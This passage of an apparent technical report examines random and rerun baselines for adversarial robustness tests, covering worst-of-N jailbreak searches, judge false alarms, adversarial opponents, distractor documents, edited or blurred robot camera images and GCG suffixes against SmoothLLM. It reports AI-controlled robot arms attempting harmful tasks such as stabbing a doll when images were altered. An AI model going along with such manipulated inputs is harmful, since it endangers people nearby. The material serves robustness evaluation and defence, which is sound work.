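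Jones and colleagues tried this on queries that sought harmful instructions, with 100 to 1,000 test queries and 10,000 to 90,000 in the simulated deployment. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), so the remaining forecasts must have missed by a factor of several thousand on average. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, versus 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

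Unlike the 3/n bound, the forecast depends on the tail keeping its shape beyond the observed range. Jones and colleagues tested the forecast over at most three orders of magnitude, and always with test and deployment queries from the same source. Attackers who adapt their queries to the model would break that condition. Direct optimization doesn't need that condition, but it can miss failures and can find ones too rare to occur in practice.

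The forecasts can also help divide a budget when candidates differ in price. In another experiment, a tester seeking the single most effective query could buy n queries from a cheap language model or between a tenth and a hundredth as many from a better one. Choosing by forecast identified the better purchase in 63% of settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two outcomes differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

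### When the judge makes mistakes

When a model writes free text, evaluators usually have another model judge whether each answer is harmful. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability f, then it flags at least one of N harmless answers with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N. At f = 1%, that is 22% for 25 answers and 99% for 500. Even with a judge that is rarely wrong, a worst-of-N search can therefore produce a failure rate near 100% for a model that gave no harmful answers.

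The judge's errors distort a comparison when it judges more answers from one method than from the other. If an attack submits one final answer per input and random search submits 25, the errors inflate the random result far more and make the attack look less useful than it is. An attack that queries the judge at every step looks more useful than it is, because the errors inflate its result more.

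Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, found that repeated random edits to requests can make safety-trained language models give unsafe answers more often. To limit false alarms, they count a success only when the share of flagged answers exceeds a threshold, which they set using human ratings of 1,220 examples.

A threshold reduces false alarms but also causes the test to miss real failures. If a success requires at least three flagged answers out of 25, a judge with f = 1% raises a false alarm on only 0.2% of harmless inputs instead of 22%. But even with a perfect judge, an input that produces a harmful answer 4% of the time would pass the threshold in only 8% of tests, although at least one harmful answer would appear in 64% of them. Vega and colleagues chose thresholds that balance the two kinds of error. The resulting rate measures how often inputs reach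 the threshold rather than how often at least one draw succeeds, so it isn't comparable with a worst-of-N rate from a study without a threshold.

The calculation assumes that the judge errs independently on each answer. In practice, a judge may repeatedly flag harmless answers to the same request, perhaps because they quote the request. Extra draws then add fewer false alarms, but a threshold can't remove the ones that remain. Having people check the flagged answers works in either case and takes little time when there are few.

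Random variation in a simulator has the same effect as a fallible judge. Suppose a robot's return averages 3,000 with a standard deviation of 500, only because its starting position varies. The lowest return in 50 episodes will typically be about 1,900, even if the perturbations do nothing. An evaluator who tries 50 random perturbations for one episode each and picks the one with the lowest return will mostly have picked an unlucky start. Running the chosen perturbation again on fresh episodes measures its harm without this bias.

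## When a random baseline is uninformative

A random baseline can be uninformative even when it matches the attack's size, type of edit and search budget. The noise may be too weak, too strong or drawn from the wrong set. The model may have trained on that noise, or may fail just as often with no perturbation. An evaluator can check for each of these problems. Some attacks have no random counterpart and need a different control.

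### Noise that does no harm

If noise is harmless at every permitted size, any attack that works at all will beat it, so beating it doesn't show that the attack is good. Noise is often harmless when a model has many inputs, because random changes largely cancel. In the linear score with 28,224 inputs, an attack that achieved only 5% of the worst-case shift would still move the score about eight times as far as a typical draw of random signs.

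In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2021) deliberately chose a perturbation size at which Gaussian noise hardly affected policies for Atari games. In six games, the noise lowered the policy's score by between 3% and 8% of the gap between its normal score and the score from always taking the worst action. This choice suited the goal of finding directions far more harmful than random ones, but it meant that any effective attack was bound to beat the noise.

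A simple check is to raise the noise until it does as much harm as the attack, then report the ratio of the two sizes. Suppose an attack at ε = 0.01 removes 60% of a policy's return and noise at that size removes none. The attack's advantage is modest if noise matches its damage at 0.03 and very large if the noise has to reach 1, but the results at 0.01 are the same in both cases. Because the larger noise lies outside the permitted set, this comparison measures the attack's advantage but isn't a matched control.

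Noise can also look harmless because the score is too coarse to show its effect. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the gender in 4,472 short biographies and asked a language model whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit. But the log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20 units, so few answers changed. The swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

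They recommend comparing the model's probabilities before and after the edit, for example with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_k P_k\log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k}+\tfrac12\sum_k Q_k\log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q),$$

where P and Q are the two sets of probabilities over the possible answers k. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the divergence is about 0.02, while the flip rate is zero.

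### Noise that destroys the task

Random noise may be so strong that the model gets almost everything wrong, whether or not the perturbation is optimised. This may be what happened on PasswordMatch, where random and optimised suffixes both flipped every answer the classifier had got right. Suppose noise flips 96 of 100 answers and an attack flips 98. The choice of perturbation may hardly matter, or it may matter but make little visible difference because both flip nearly every answer. Repeating the comparison with a fifth as many edits can help tell which explanation is right. If the noise now flips 8 answers and the attack flips 70, the choice matters a great deal.

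A second check, which must be the same for attack and noise, is whether the change preserves the correct answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) accepts a reworded or misspelled problem only if its numbers and correct answer are unchanged. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) changed names or number formats in school mathematics problems, such as writing "60 percent" for "60%". It discarded every pair in which the change introduced an ambiguity and kept 677 pairs.

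A robot's task has no correct answers to check against, so the evaluator has to find out whether any policy could still do the task under such noise. Training a new policy under the noise is a partial test. If the new policy recovers most of the clean return, the readings still contain enough information. If it fails, either the readings no longer contain enough information or the training went badly. The Reacher experiments, where every reading could be wrong by one and a half times its usual spread, would be a good place to try this test.

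### Noise from a different set

The main experiments in *Compared to What?* test deliberate edits rather than attacks, but they need the same kind of control. Swapping the patient's gender changed a model's answer to 14.9% of 919 medical questions, but paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, so most of the apparent gender bias could be sensitivity to any change in wording.

A paraphrase is a fair control only if it changes about as much text as the edit it is compared with. Yang and colleagues paraphrased 100 patient descriptions at five levels, from 5% to 60% of the tokens. Over that range, the share of changed answers to whether the patient could manage at home rose from 6% to 14%. A baseline would therefore hide a real effect if it changed too many tokens and create a false one if it changed too few.

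A reanalysis of an earlier medical study used a language model to write paraphrases that changed nearly the same share of tokens as the targeted edit, within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts failed, it used the closest paraphrase below the target. Against this baseline, only 5 of 120 tests reached significance, and none of the five involved gender. The paraphrases may have changed some meanings, which would make the baseline too harmful and the tests too strict. A nonsignificant result means that the data can't distinguish the edit's effect from a paraphrase's, but the edit may still have an effect.

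An evaluator can catch a mismatch by checking every random draw against the attack's constraints and every attack against the noise's constraints. Sizes need a separate comparison, since two perturbations can obey the same limit and still differ in size.

Yang and colleagues also tested the whole procedure on edits with known effects. They swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The swap should change the answer, and it did in 87% of cases for a small model and 96% for a larger one, far above the paraphrase baseline. They also raised the patient's age by one year, which should not change the answer to the same question. On the small model, four of five measures found no effect and the fifth found a barely significant one, which is unsurprising across five tests.

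### A model that has trained on the noise

Training on random noise teaches a model to withstand that noise, which then becomes a poor measure of how the model handles disturbance in general. Suppose noise costs a policy 300 points of return and an attack costs it 600, a noise share of 50%. After training on the same noise, the losses are 15 and 500, and the noise share is 3%. The share fell because the policy learned to cope with the noise used as the control, so it isn't good evidence that nearly all of the remaining weakness is directed. The attack does slightly less harm than before. The image classifiers that Engstrom and colleagues trained on random rotations had the same problem.

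Evaluators should therefore report both losses before and after training, and add a random perturbation that wasn't used in training. If the policy trained on uniform noise redrawn at every step, the new control could move every sensor by the full ε in a random direction and hold that error for the episode. A policy that remembers recent readings can average out fresh noise but not a constant error. If the loss rises from 15 points under the training noise to 200 under the new control, the policy has learned to handle only one kind of noise. Such training still has some value, since retraining on large noise gave the Pong policy some protection from small attacks.

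### The same input, run again

Because language models often sample their words, a second run of the same prompt may fail where the first succeeded. If the model is right on a given input with probability q and the runs are independent, rerunning the inputs it first got right gives an attack success rate of

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}{\mathbb{E}[q]}$$

without any perturbation. With q = 0.9 on every input, this is 10%. If the model is always right on 90% of inputs and always wrong on the rest, it is zero, so accuracy alone doesn't reveal the problem. Searches make it worse. With q = 0.9, an "attack" that reran the unchanged input up to 25 times and stopped at the first error would succeed 93% of the time.

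The rerun control measures this directly. The evaluator runs the unchanged input as many times as the attack runs its candidates, with the same settings, stopping rule and judge. A robustness test needs this control even at temperature 0, where a model always takes its highest-scoring token. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) uses temperature 0 so that changed answers come from the prompt and not from sampling. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server batches several requests together, and that the batch size can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. The same prompt can then produce different text depending on what other users have sent.

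*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that variation between reruns was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Small perturbations also flip answers most easily when the model's top answers have similar probabilities, so reruns and perturbations probably flip many of the same answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the variation depends on the number and type of graphics processors and on the batch size. The reruns should therefore use the same hardware as the attack, under a similar load.

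How much scores vary between identical runs depends on the task and the service. *Merlin* (2026) ran the same prompts three times at temperature 0, with ten examples for each task and service. On a long-text task, no score varied on any of four services. On a classification task, three of the ten scores varied on the Llama service, one with GPT-5.1, and none with Gemini or Claude. With only ten examples, a count of zero is still compatible with a true rate of up to 26%.

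The control can also show which perturbations change results more than a rerun does. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) had models choose between a sure payment and a 50% chance of 20 game tokens, and estimated the payment at which each model was indifferent. For Claude Opus 5, the estimate had a standard deviation of 0.31 across reruns. If every estimate varies this much, chance alone would make two estimates differ by 0.35 on average, and the highest and lowest of three by 0.53.

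| Change to the task | Versions compared | Largest difference | Expected from reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the two options | 2 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Offers shown together or separately | 2 | 1.46 | 0.35 |
| Format of the response | 3 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

The first two changes seem to have a real effect, while the third's effect is no larger than chance would produce. The other three frontier models varied far less on nearly every measure. Higher values on these measures mean less stability, yet the paper's text describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four.

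Rerunning the same prompt as a control can't replace a random perturbation. Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt and found that in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than rerunning did. In 12 of those 14, the edit's effect could not be distinguished from that of a paraphrase.

### Opponents instead of perturbations

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, studied an attacker that controls the victim's opponent in a two-player game between simulated robots. The attacker can't alter the victim's sensor readings, but the victim observes the positions of the opponent's joints. The victims were policies that other researchers had trained for 680 to 1,360 million time steps against old versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues kept each victim fixed and trained a new opponent for 20 million time steps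 to beat it. The new opponent had no access to the victim's network and received a reward only at the end of each game.

No value of ε describes such an attack, because the opponent may take any position its body allows. The controls are therefore an opponent that takes random actions, one that exerts no control and collapses, and ordinary trained opponents. The table shows the share of 1,000 games that each opponent won in *You Shall Not Pass*, where the victim has to run past a blocker. The masked victim is the same policy, but it always receives a typical starting position instead of the blocker's real position.

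| Blocker | Wins against normal victim | Wins against masked victim |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions, or no control | under 1% | – |
| Ordinary trained opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | at most 1% |

The adversary never stands up. It lies in a contorted position, and the runner, its victim, falls over without being touched. The results with random and lifeless blockers are evidence against the idea that any strange opponent would make the runner fall. The random blocker almost never won, although it produced activity in the victim's network almost as unusual as the adversary did. The test with a masked victim rules out physical obstruction, because the same adversary is nearly harmless when the runner can't see it.

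In *Kick and Defend*, a penalty shootout, goalkeepers that acted randomly or not at all won 30% to 50% of games, presumably because the kicker often missed. An adversary's win rate there means little until the reader subtracts this figure. The attack was also less reliable in *Sumo Humans*, where a player who falls loses, and it did worse than ordinary opponents against two of the three victims.

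Gleave and colleagues conclude that most victims are robust to unusual observations that are not adversarially optimised, but two unusual opponents are weak evidence for this. Random commands to the joints largely cancel from one step to the next, so the random blocker probably collapses much the same way in every game, while the adversary holds a particular pose. Blockers frozen in many randomly chosen poses would test the claim better.

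An adversary can stop being a useful test, just as noise can. After further training against the adversary, the runner lost to it in only about 10% of games. A new adversary trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping it. Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, add that the method relies heavily on the game being zero-sum, meaning the victim loses whatever the opponent gains. In other games, the opponent's reward doesn't measure harm to the victim, so evaluators should compare the victim's own return against each opponent.

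### Attackers without training

When an attack rewrites a text freely, random edits have no share of changed tokens to match. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves that share blank in its results for a rival method of this kind. Its own attack replaces individual tokens, but its control, the same attacker before training, would also suit free rewriting.

The attacker is BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, plus a small trainable layer. Reinforcement learning rewards it for replacements that lower a classifier's confidence in the correct label. The classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. At test time, the attack finds the three most influential tokens, considers up to 40 replacements for each and keeps the most damaging. The untrained attacker runs the same search with BERT's original suggestions.

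| Test set | Accuracy after trained attack | Accuracy after untrained attack | Tokens changed, trained | Tokens changed, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.0% | 5.7% | 5.1% | 6.0% |
| MNLI, matched | 0.9% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 0.8% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 4.2% |

Training made the attack stronger even though it changed fewer tokens, so larger edits can't explain the improvement. But if the SNLI classifier was right 90% of the time before the attack, the untrained attacker already lowered its accuracy by 96% as much as the trained one. The comparison isolates what the attacker learned from the classifier, which is a small part of the total effect, but it doesn't measure the effect of the search. A further control could put BERT's first suggestion at three random positions without consulting the classifier. For free rewriting, the equivalent is a single paraphrase from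 the same rewriting model, without feedback from the target.

### Shuffled and borrowed perturbations

An evaluator can also start from the attack's own perturbation and break its link to the input or the model. The next table shows what these substitutes, the untrained attacker, and a weaker attack each share with the original attack.

| Control | Shared with the attack | Removed |
|---|---|---|
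| Values of the perturbation shuffled | All sizes of change, and their average | Which input value gets which change |
| Perturbation moved to another input | The whole perturbation, including its pattern | Its fit to this input |
| Perturbation computed for another model or game | Method, size and general kind of pattern | Its fit to this model |
| Untrained attacker | Type of edit, search and budget | What the attacker learned |
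| Weaker attack | Perturbation set and goal | Part of the search |

Shuffling, which seems the most natural of these controls, can make the control either too strong or too weak. If a score is the sum of its inputs, the worst perturbation raises every input by ε, and shuffling leaves it unchanged. The control would then do as much harm as the attack, and the choice of direction would appear not to matter. Flipping the signs at random would show that it does. With images, shuffling can make the control too weak because it turns a smooth patch into fine-grained noise that a network may average out.

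*Back to the Baseline* (2025), a paper on explaining image classifiers, describes gentler ways to scramble an image that would also work on a perturbation. One shuffles pixels only within a small area, which keeps the changes roughly in place. Another scrambles the phases of the image's spatial frequencies, which keeps the balance of coarse and fine detail. Phase scrambling preserves a perturbation's overall length but not its largest single change, so it suits an ℓ2 limit better than an ℓ∞ limit.

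Korkmaz's experiments show that borrowed perturbations can be informative. The attack searches for the smallest change that alters the policy's action, favoring changes to few pixels, then scales it to a fixed length. The table gives the harm as a percentage of the gap between the normal score and the worst possible score, averaged over ten episodes.

| Game | Gaussian noise | New perturbation for every frame | One frame's perturbation, reused | Perturbation from another game |
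|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 7.8 | 64.6 | 76.4 | 49.6 |
| RoadRunner | 2.7 | 82.1 | 96.1 | 81.6 |
| JamesBond | 3.8 | 9.8 | 61.2 | 91.0 |
| CrazyClimber | 5.4 | 75.0 | 98.0 | 99.3 |
| TimePilot | 3.1 | 81.5 | 51.7 | 31.2 |
| Pong | 4.5 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 94.6 |

The last column shows that much of the harm needs no knowledge of the game being played, even though nearly every attack in the table looks precisely targeted when compared with noise alone. Korkmaz takes this as evidence that policies for different games rely on similar fragile features. It also means that a perturbation borrowed from another game isn't a neutral control. If it does as much harm as the attack, the policy may still have a directional weakness, one that is shared across games.

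Weak perturbations computed on other models can also make a defence look more robust than it is. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022) tested a defence that scrambles pixels with a secret key. The defence appeared somewhat robust to such perturbations, though they were more effective when the other models were themselves robust. An attack on the defence itself reduced accuracy to 0%.

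A weaker attack is the easiest substitute for a random baseline to obtain, but the hardest to interpret. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) attacked a defence that applies several image transformations in random order. The basic attack drew a new order for every sample in its gradient estimate and left accuracy at 70.8%. Using the same order for all the samples in a step made the estimate less noisy and lowered accuracy to 51.4%. The 19-point difference shows how much the better gradient estimate helped the attack, but not how a random perturbation would affect accuracy.

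### Whether to keep the baseline

With this many exceptions, a critic could reasonably argue that evaluators should drop the random baseline and work on stronger attacks or planted failures instead. Publishing results for harmless noise can even mislead readers, because a row of near-zero losses makes a mediocre attack look impressive.

The usual reply is that the baseline takes almost no compute. Gleave and colleagues trained one adversary in about eight hours on four processor cores, while a random opponent needs no training. Saving compute alone wouldn't justify a misleading number, but most of the exceptions weaken only one use of the baseline. Any of them can invalidate the inference from "the attack beats noise" to "the weakness is directed". A finding that the attack does no better than noise is harder to explain away when the noise itself does harm, and the checks for mismatched sets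 and rerun variation take little time.

Even a tie with harmless noise can be useful, because it can be a reason to try another attack. In JamesBond, the attack that computed a new perturbation for every frame did no clear harm beyond that of noise, which could be mistaken for robustness. Reusing one frame's perturbation at the same size did six times as much damage as the frame-by-frame attack, because it kept pushing the policy toward a single action that stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles.

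## Noisy real-world inputs

Most of the experiments so far start from a clean input and add either random noise or an attack. Real inputs often contain errors before any attack, because people mistype, scanners misread and sensors drift. This natural noise differs from uniform random noise, so a random baseline poorly estimates the harm from natural noise. Natural noise also changes how much further harm an attack can do.

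### Errors that cluster

Uniform character noise gives every letter the same chance of changing and makes every replacement equally likely. Real errors depend on their cause and on the language. Typists hit neighbouring keys, scanners read "rn" as "m", and speech recognizers confuse words that sound alike. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) includes Turkish typed on an English keyboard, where "ş" becomes "s". A message in which "ş" appears six times then has the same error six times, which independent draws would almost never produce.

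Errors also cluster by person. Suppose people misspell 5% of words on average, and a classifier fails on any 20-word message with at least three misspellings. If every writer has the same 5% rate, the classifier fails on 7.5% of messages. If one writer in ten misspells 32% of words and the others 2%, the average is still 5%, but the classifier fails on 10.4% of messages, and those high-error writers account for 94% of the failures. If a single misspelling were enough to cause a failure, clustering would instead lower the failure rate, from 64% to 40%.

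Sensor errors are correlated over time. A gyroscope that has drifted by two degrees will still be off by about two degrees at the next reading, and an error that persists can do several times as much harm as noise of the same size drawn anew at each reading.

### Training on artificial errors

Belinkov and Bisk demonstrated the difference early on in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2018). They tested translation systems on artificial errors, such as scrambled letters and keyboard typos, and on real human mistakes. Both kinds damaged the translations, and training on artificial errors didn't reliably protect a system against the human ones. A system trained on scrambled words can learn to ignore letter order, but this helps little when someone spells a word the way it sounds.

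Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, help explain why results for one kind of noise don't carry over to another. They tested nine sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a vector. The main score measures how well the similarity between two vectors matches people's ratings of how similar the sentences are. As the share c of corrupted characters or words rose, the score fell roughly as

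$$\frac{\text{score}(c)}{\text{score}(0)}\approx e^{-kc},$$

where k is the model's decay rate. When words went missing, k was between 1.41 and 1.57 for all nine models. When random characters replaced the originals, it ranged from 5.68 to 8.70. Losing 10% of the words therefore leaves about 86% of the score for any of these models, while corrupting 10% of the characters leaves between 42% and 57%.

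Tao and colleagues trace most of this difference to tokenizers. At the same corruption rate, character noise disturbed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as missing words did, depending on the tokenizer. Tokenization matters even when the text is intact. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) split intact text in 27 languages into other valid tokens and found that scores fell by 10% to 24% on average, depending on the model.

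Eighteen language models showed the same difference between word and character noise, but to a lesser degree. An evaluator can therefore use one model's tolerance for missing words as a rough guide to another's, but has to measure the character-noise baseline on the model under test.

The study's keyboard and scanner errors come from substitution rules applied at one rate, so they resemble real errors in form but don't cluster by writer as real errors do. They can show how a model responds to a given error rate, but predicting how often it will fail in use also requires data on how error rates vary between writers.

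### Languages and wording

To isolate the effect of the tokenizer, Altıntaş and colleagues trained the 14 language models in TokSuite with the same architecture, training data mix and starting values for shared tokens, but with different tokenizers. Native speakers of English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish then altered simple questions in ways that real users might, for example by leaving out optional accent marks in Farsi. The noise did disproportionate harm in the languages other than English. A random baseline measured on English text could therefore make a model look safer than it is for people who use it in other languages.

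Two unconventional tokenizers were substantially more robust than the standard ones. One of them, ByT5, works on single bytes, so a typing error can't break a familiar token into unfamiliar pieces. ByT5's robustness can't come from training on more text, because all the models trained on about 100 billion tokens, which for ByT5 was less than a quarter as much text as for the Gemma-2 tokenizer.

Altıntaş and colleagues deliberately used easy questions, such as the capital of France, and kept only those that more than 70% of the models answered correctly. This makes the damage from a perturbation easier to see, but it also selects some answers that were right by luck. Part of the drop after a perturbation may occur because the models don't get lucky again, which an unrelated, harmless rewording would reveal.

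Natural variation can be free of errors. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) made small changes to test examples at every level of language, from spelling to dialect. A language model wrote the changes and people checked them. Overall, models were more brittle to fluent changes in syntax and style, and especially to negation, than to corruption such as flipped letters, so a baseline of random typos would have missed the most damaging changes. Larger models did better only on surface changes.

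Negation often changes the correct answer, so it falls outside the perturbation sets in this report. *FLUKE* allows for that by asking people to label the altered examples afresh. Its score is the share of examples on which the model goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right:

$$U=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|m_i-o_i| ,$$

where o_i and m_i are 1 if the model is right on the original and the modified example, and 0 otherwise. Counting both directions has a cost when answers vary from run to run. A model with an independent 90% chance of being right each time would score 18 on two runs of an unchanged example, so U needs a rerun control even more than an attack success rate does.

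Wording may also affect medical advice. Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) altered non-clinical features of patients' messages, for example by adding typos or making the patient sound less certain. They reported that language models then more often advised patients to manage their condition at home. If some groups of patients write this way more than others, the harm falls mainly on those groups. But in *Compared to What?*, paraphrases alone changed up to 14% of the answers about home care, so an evaluator can attribute an effect to tone or typos only if it is larger than the effect of ordinary rewording.

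### Irrelevant documents and old conversations

Language models increasingly work with retrieved documents, tool outputs and long conversations, much of which may have nothing to do with the question. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, built a test called NoisyBench around this problem at KAIST, a Korean university, and LG AI Research. They took 11 existing datasets and ran each in four settings:

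- the original question alone
- with a randomly chosen document
- with a randomly chosen chat history
- with a "hard negative", a passage that a language model wrote to resemble material for that question without helping to answer it

ZDNet Korea reported that the score of Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 77.8% to 48% when confusing information was added. Both figures are in the paper, but the lower one comes from the hard negatives. The table gives the model's overall scores and its scores on two of the datasets, BBQ, which tests for social bias, and a set of retail customer-service tasks that require tools. The unweighted means are calculated from the published scores.

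| Added material | Published average | Plain mean | BBQ | Retail tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 80.2 | 94.0 | 74.8 |
| Random document | 70.8 | 74.2 | 90.0 | 70.4 |
| Random chat history | 62.5 | 67.3 | 84.0 | 40.0 |
| Hard negative | 48.0 | 57.0 | 60.5 | 25.2 |

A truly irrelevant document lowered the model's score by 7 points, and a truly irrelevant conversation lowered it by about 15. These are serious losses, but they are about a quarter and about half of the 30 points in the headline comparison, respectively. The article also says that randomly mixed information cut the BBQ score from 94% to 60%. This mistake comes from the paper, whose text attributes the drop to random distractors although its table lists the 60.5 under hard negatives.

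The published average is the harmonic mean of the scores on 11 datasets, so a single very low score can dominate it. This matters most for the claim that scores fell by up to 80%, which comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters. Its published average fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard negatives, mostly because its score on the retail tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8. Its arithmetic mean fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. The full-sized DeepSeek-R1 lost 34% on the published average.

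Nobody uses the tested model to choose hard negatives, so they are not an attack in this report's sense. They come from a more harmful set of perturbations than random documents do. The extra damage shows that resemblance to the question matters, but it doesn't measure what an attacker could achieve by searching. If a hard negative states something false, a model that is supposed to rely on the supplied documents may also have good reason to answer differently, so it is especially important here to check that the perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged.

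Lee and colleagues also gave models tools and let them work in several steps. This helped on clean inputs, but under all three kinds of noise the models did worse than they did without tools. The researchers suggest that misleading information picked up early persists through later planning steps, much as a sensor error persists in a robot.

Training on distractors didn't reliably help either. Ordinary supervised training on a set with all three kinds of added material lowered a small Qwen model's average with random documents from 35.7 to 21.2. Lee and colleagues propose a reinforcement-learning reward for identifying the helpful information, and ZDNet Korea reports that the reward raised one model's score from 38% to 55%. The paper prints 55.5 for that model, but the harmonic mean of the 11 scores beside it is 44.6. Using 44.6, the gain over reinforcement learning without the new reward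 is about 7 points instead of 17.

### Blurred cameras and printed patches

Robocurve, a US company that tests robot safety, announced results for degraded camera images in November 2026. According to ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026), five AI models each controlled two robot arms while the company told them to do harmful things, such as stabbing a doll. The score was the share of trials in which the model attempted the task. Arab 48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026) explains that the models used three low-resolution cameras and that the blur imitated a poor lens. In a third condition, the company edited the images to make the dangerous objects look harmless, for example by turning the doll into an apple.

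| Images | Harmful attempts out of 300 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 81 | 27% |
| Blurred | 263 | 88% |
| Edited | 291 | 97% |

The edits added 70 percentage points compared with unaltered images. Blur alone added 61, though nobody tailored it to a particular model or scene. An evaluator who tested only the edits would have attributed the failure to deception, when a dirty lens might also cause it.

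The two conditions test different things, though. When an apple replaces the doll, the images no longer contain a reason to refuse, so an attempt shows mainly that whoever controls the images controls the robot. With a blurred doll, a cautious model could still refuse or ask for a better view. The company's 300 trials were 12 repeats of each of 25 combinations of model and task, so they provide less information than 300 independent trials would. No trial combined blur and edits, so the results can't show how one affects the other.

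In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) attacked the policy of a real toy robot. The robot had learned to drive around a closed playground without collisions by going forward, turning left or turning right. They computed an image intended to make the robot choose a bad action, printed it and placed it in the camera's view. They optimised the image over random crops, rotations and changes in brightness and contrast so that it would still work despite imprecise mounting and distortion from the printer and camera.

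The table gives the success rates over 50 viewing angles. The white-box attack used the policy's internals, while the black-box attack only queried it.

| Position of the patch | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| Directly in front | 55% | 50% |
| Below | 48% | 38% |
| Above | 42% | 33% |
| Right | 37% | 31% |
| Left | 33% | 29% |

Even an attack built to tolerate imperfect conditions lost up to 22 points when the patch moved. The remaining successes are harder to interpret because the experiment reports no control with a blank sheet or random pattern. A robot choosing at random among three actions would pick the target action a third of the time. The trained policy doesn't choose at random, but it may take the target action from some angles without any patch, and an unfamiliar sheet of paper may change its action whatever the pattern. A random pattern of the same size,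 printed on the same printer and mounted in the same positions, would have separated these effects from that of the adversarial pattern. Pan and colleagues tested random noise in their driving simulation and found it harmless, but that result doesn't show how a robot would respond to an unfamiliar object on a playground.

Some physical attacks tolerate natural variation better. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes attacks with misleading text that still worked on a small robotic car in varying light. The team planned further tests in conditions such as heavy rain. Legible text has an advantage over a finely tuned pattern in such conditions because people design lettering to be readable in them.

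### What noise does to an attack

Natural noise raises the baseline failure rate against which an attack's added harm must be measured. If a classifier fails on 20% of noisy messages and on 50% when an attack is added, the attack added 30 percentage points. Comparing the 50% with a clean failure rate of 5% would wrongly attribute 45 points to the attack. The usual attack success rate, which is computed only on inputs the model handled correctly before the perturbation, avoids this mistake if those inputs already contained the noise. However, inputs that the model handles correctly despite the noise are also likely to be the easier ones.

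Noise can also make an attack fail. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents SmoothLLM, a defence that exploits this. It makes several copies of a request, changes random characters in each, runs the language model on all of them and goes by the majority of the results. Suffixes from GCG fail much more often after such changes because the search fitted them to an exact sequence of tokens.

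How much noise a suffix can withstand depends on how many changes it takes to break it. Suppose a suffix has 100 characters and each has a 5% chance of changing. If one change is enough to break the suffix, it survives 0.6% of the time. If five are needed, it survives 44% of the time. SmoothLLM strengthens the defence by taking a majority vote across noisy copies. A suffix that survives in 20% of copies wins a majority among five only 6% of the time. Natural noise acts once, without a vote, so SmoothLLM's results overstate the protection that ordinary errors would give.

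Noise can disrupt an attack only if it is introduced after the attacker has finished. A robot's camera can add noise to a printed patch, and a scanner may do the same to a forged document. But a suffix sent straight to a language model arrives exactly as the attacker wrote it, even if other users make many typos. An attacker who expects noise can also account for it when designing the attack, as Pan and colleagues did with their patch. If an attack fails because of noise that the attacker didn't account for, the failure is therefore only weak evidence of robustness.

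The third effect helps the attacker, because noise may push an input close enough to failure that a smaller attack succeeds. The same noise can help one attack and hinder another, as the linear score from the section on random and worst-case perturbations shows. Suppose the score is the sum of 100 inputs and starts 10 units above the threshold for failure. Natural noise shifts it by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5. An attack that moves every input by 0.05 lowers the score by 5, and one that moves every input by 0.15 lowers it by 15.

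| | Failures without noise | Failures with noise |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 2% |
| Attack of 0.05 per input | 0% | 16% |
| Attack of 0.15 per input | 100% | 84% |

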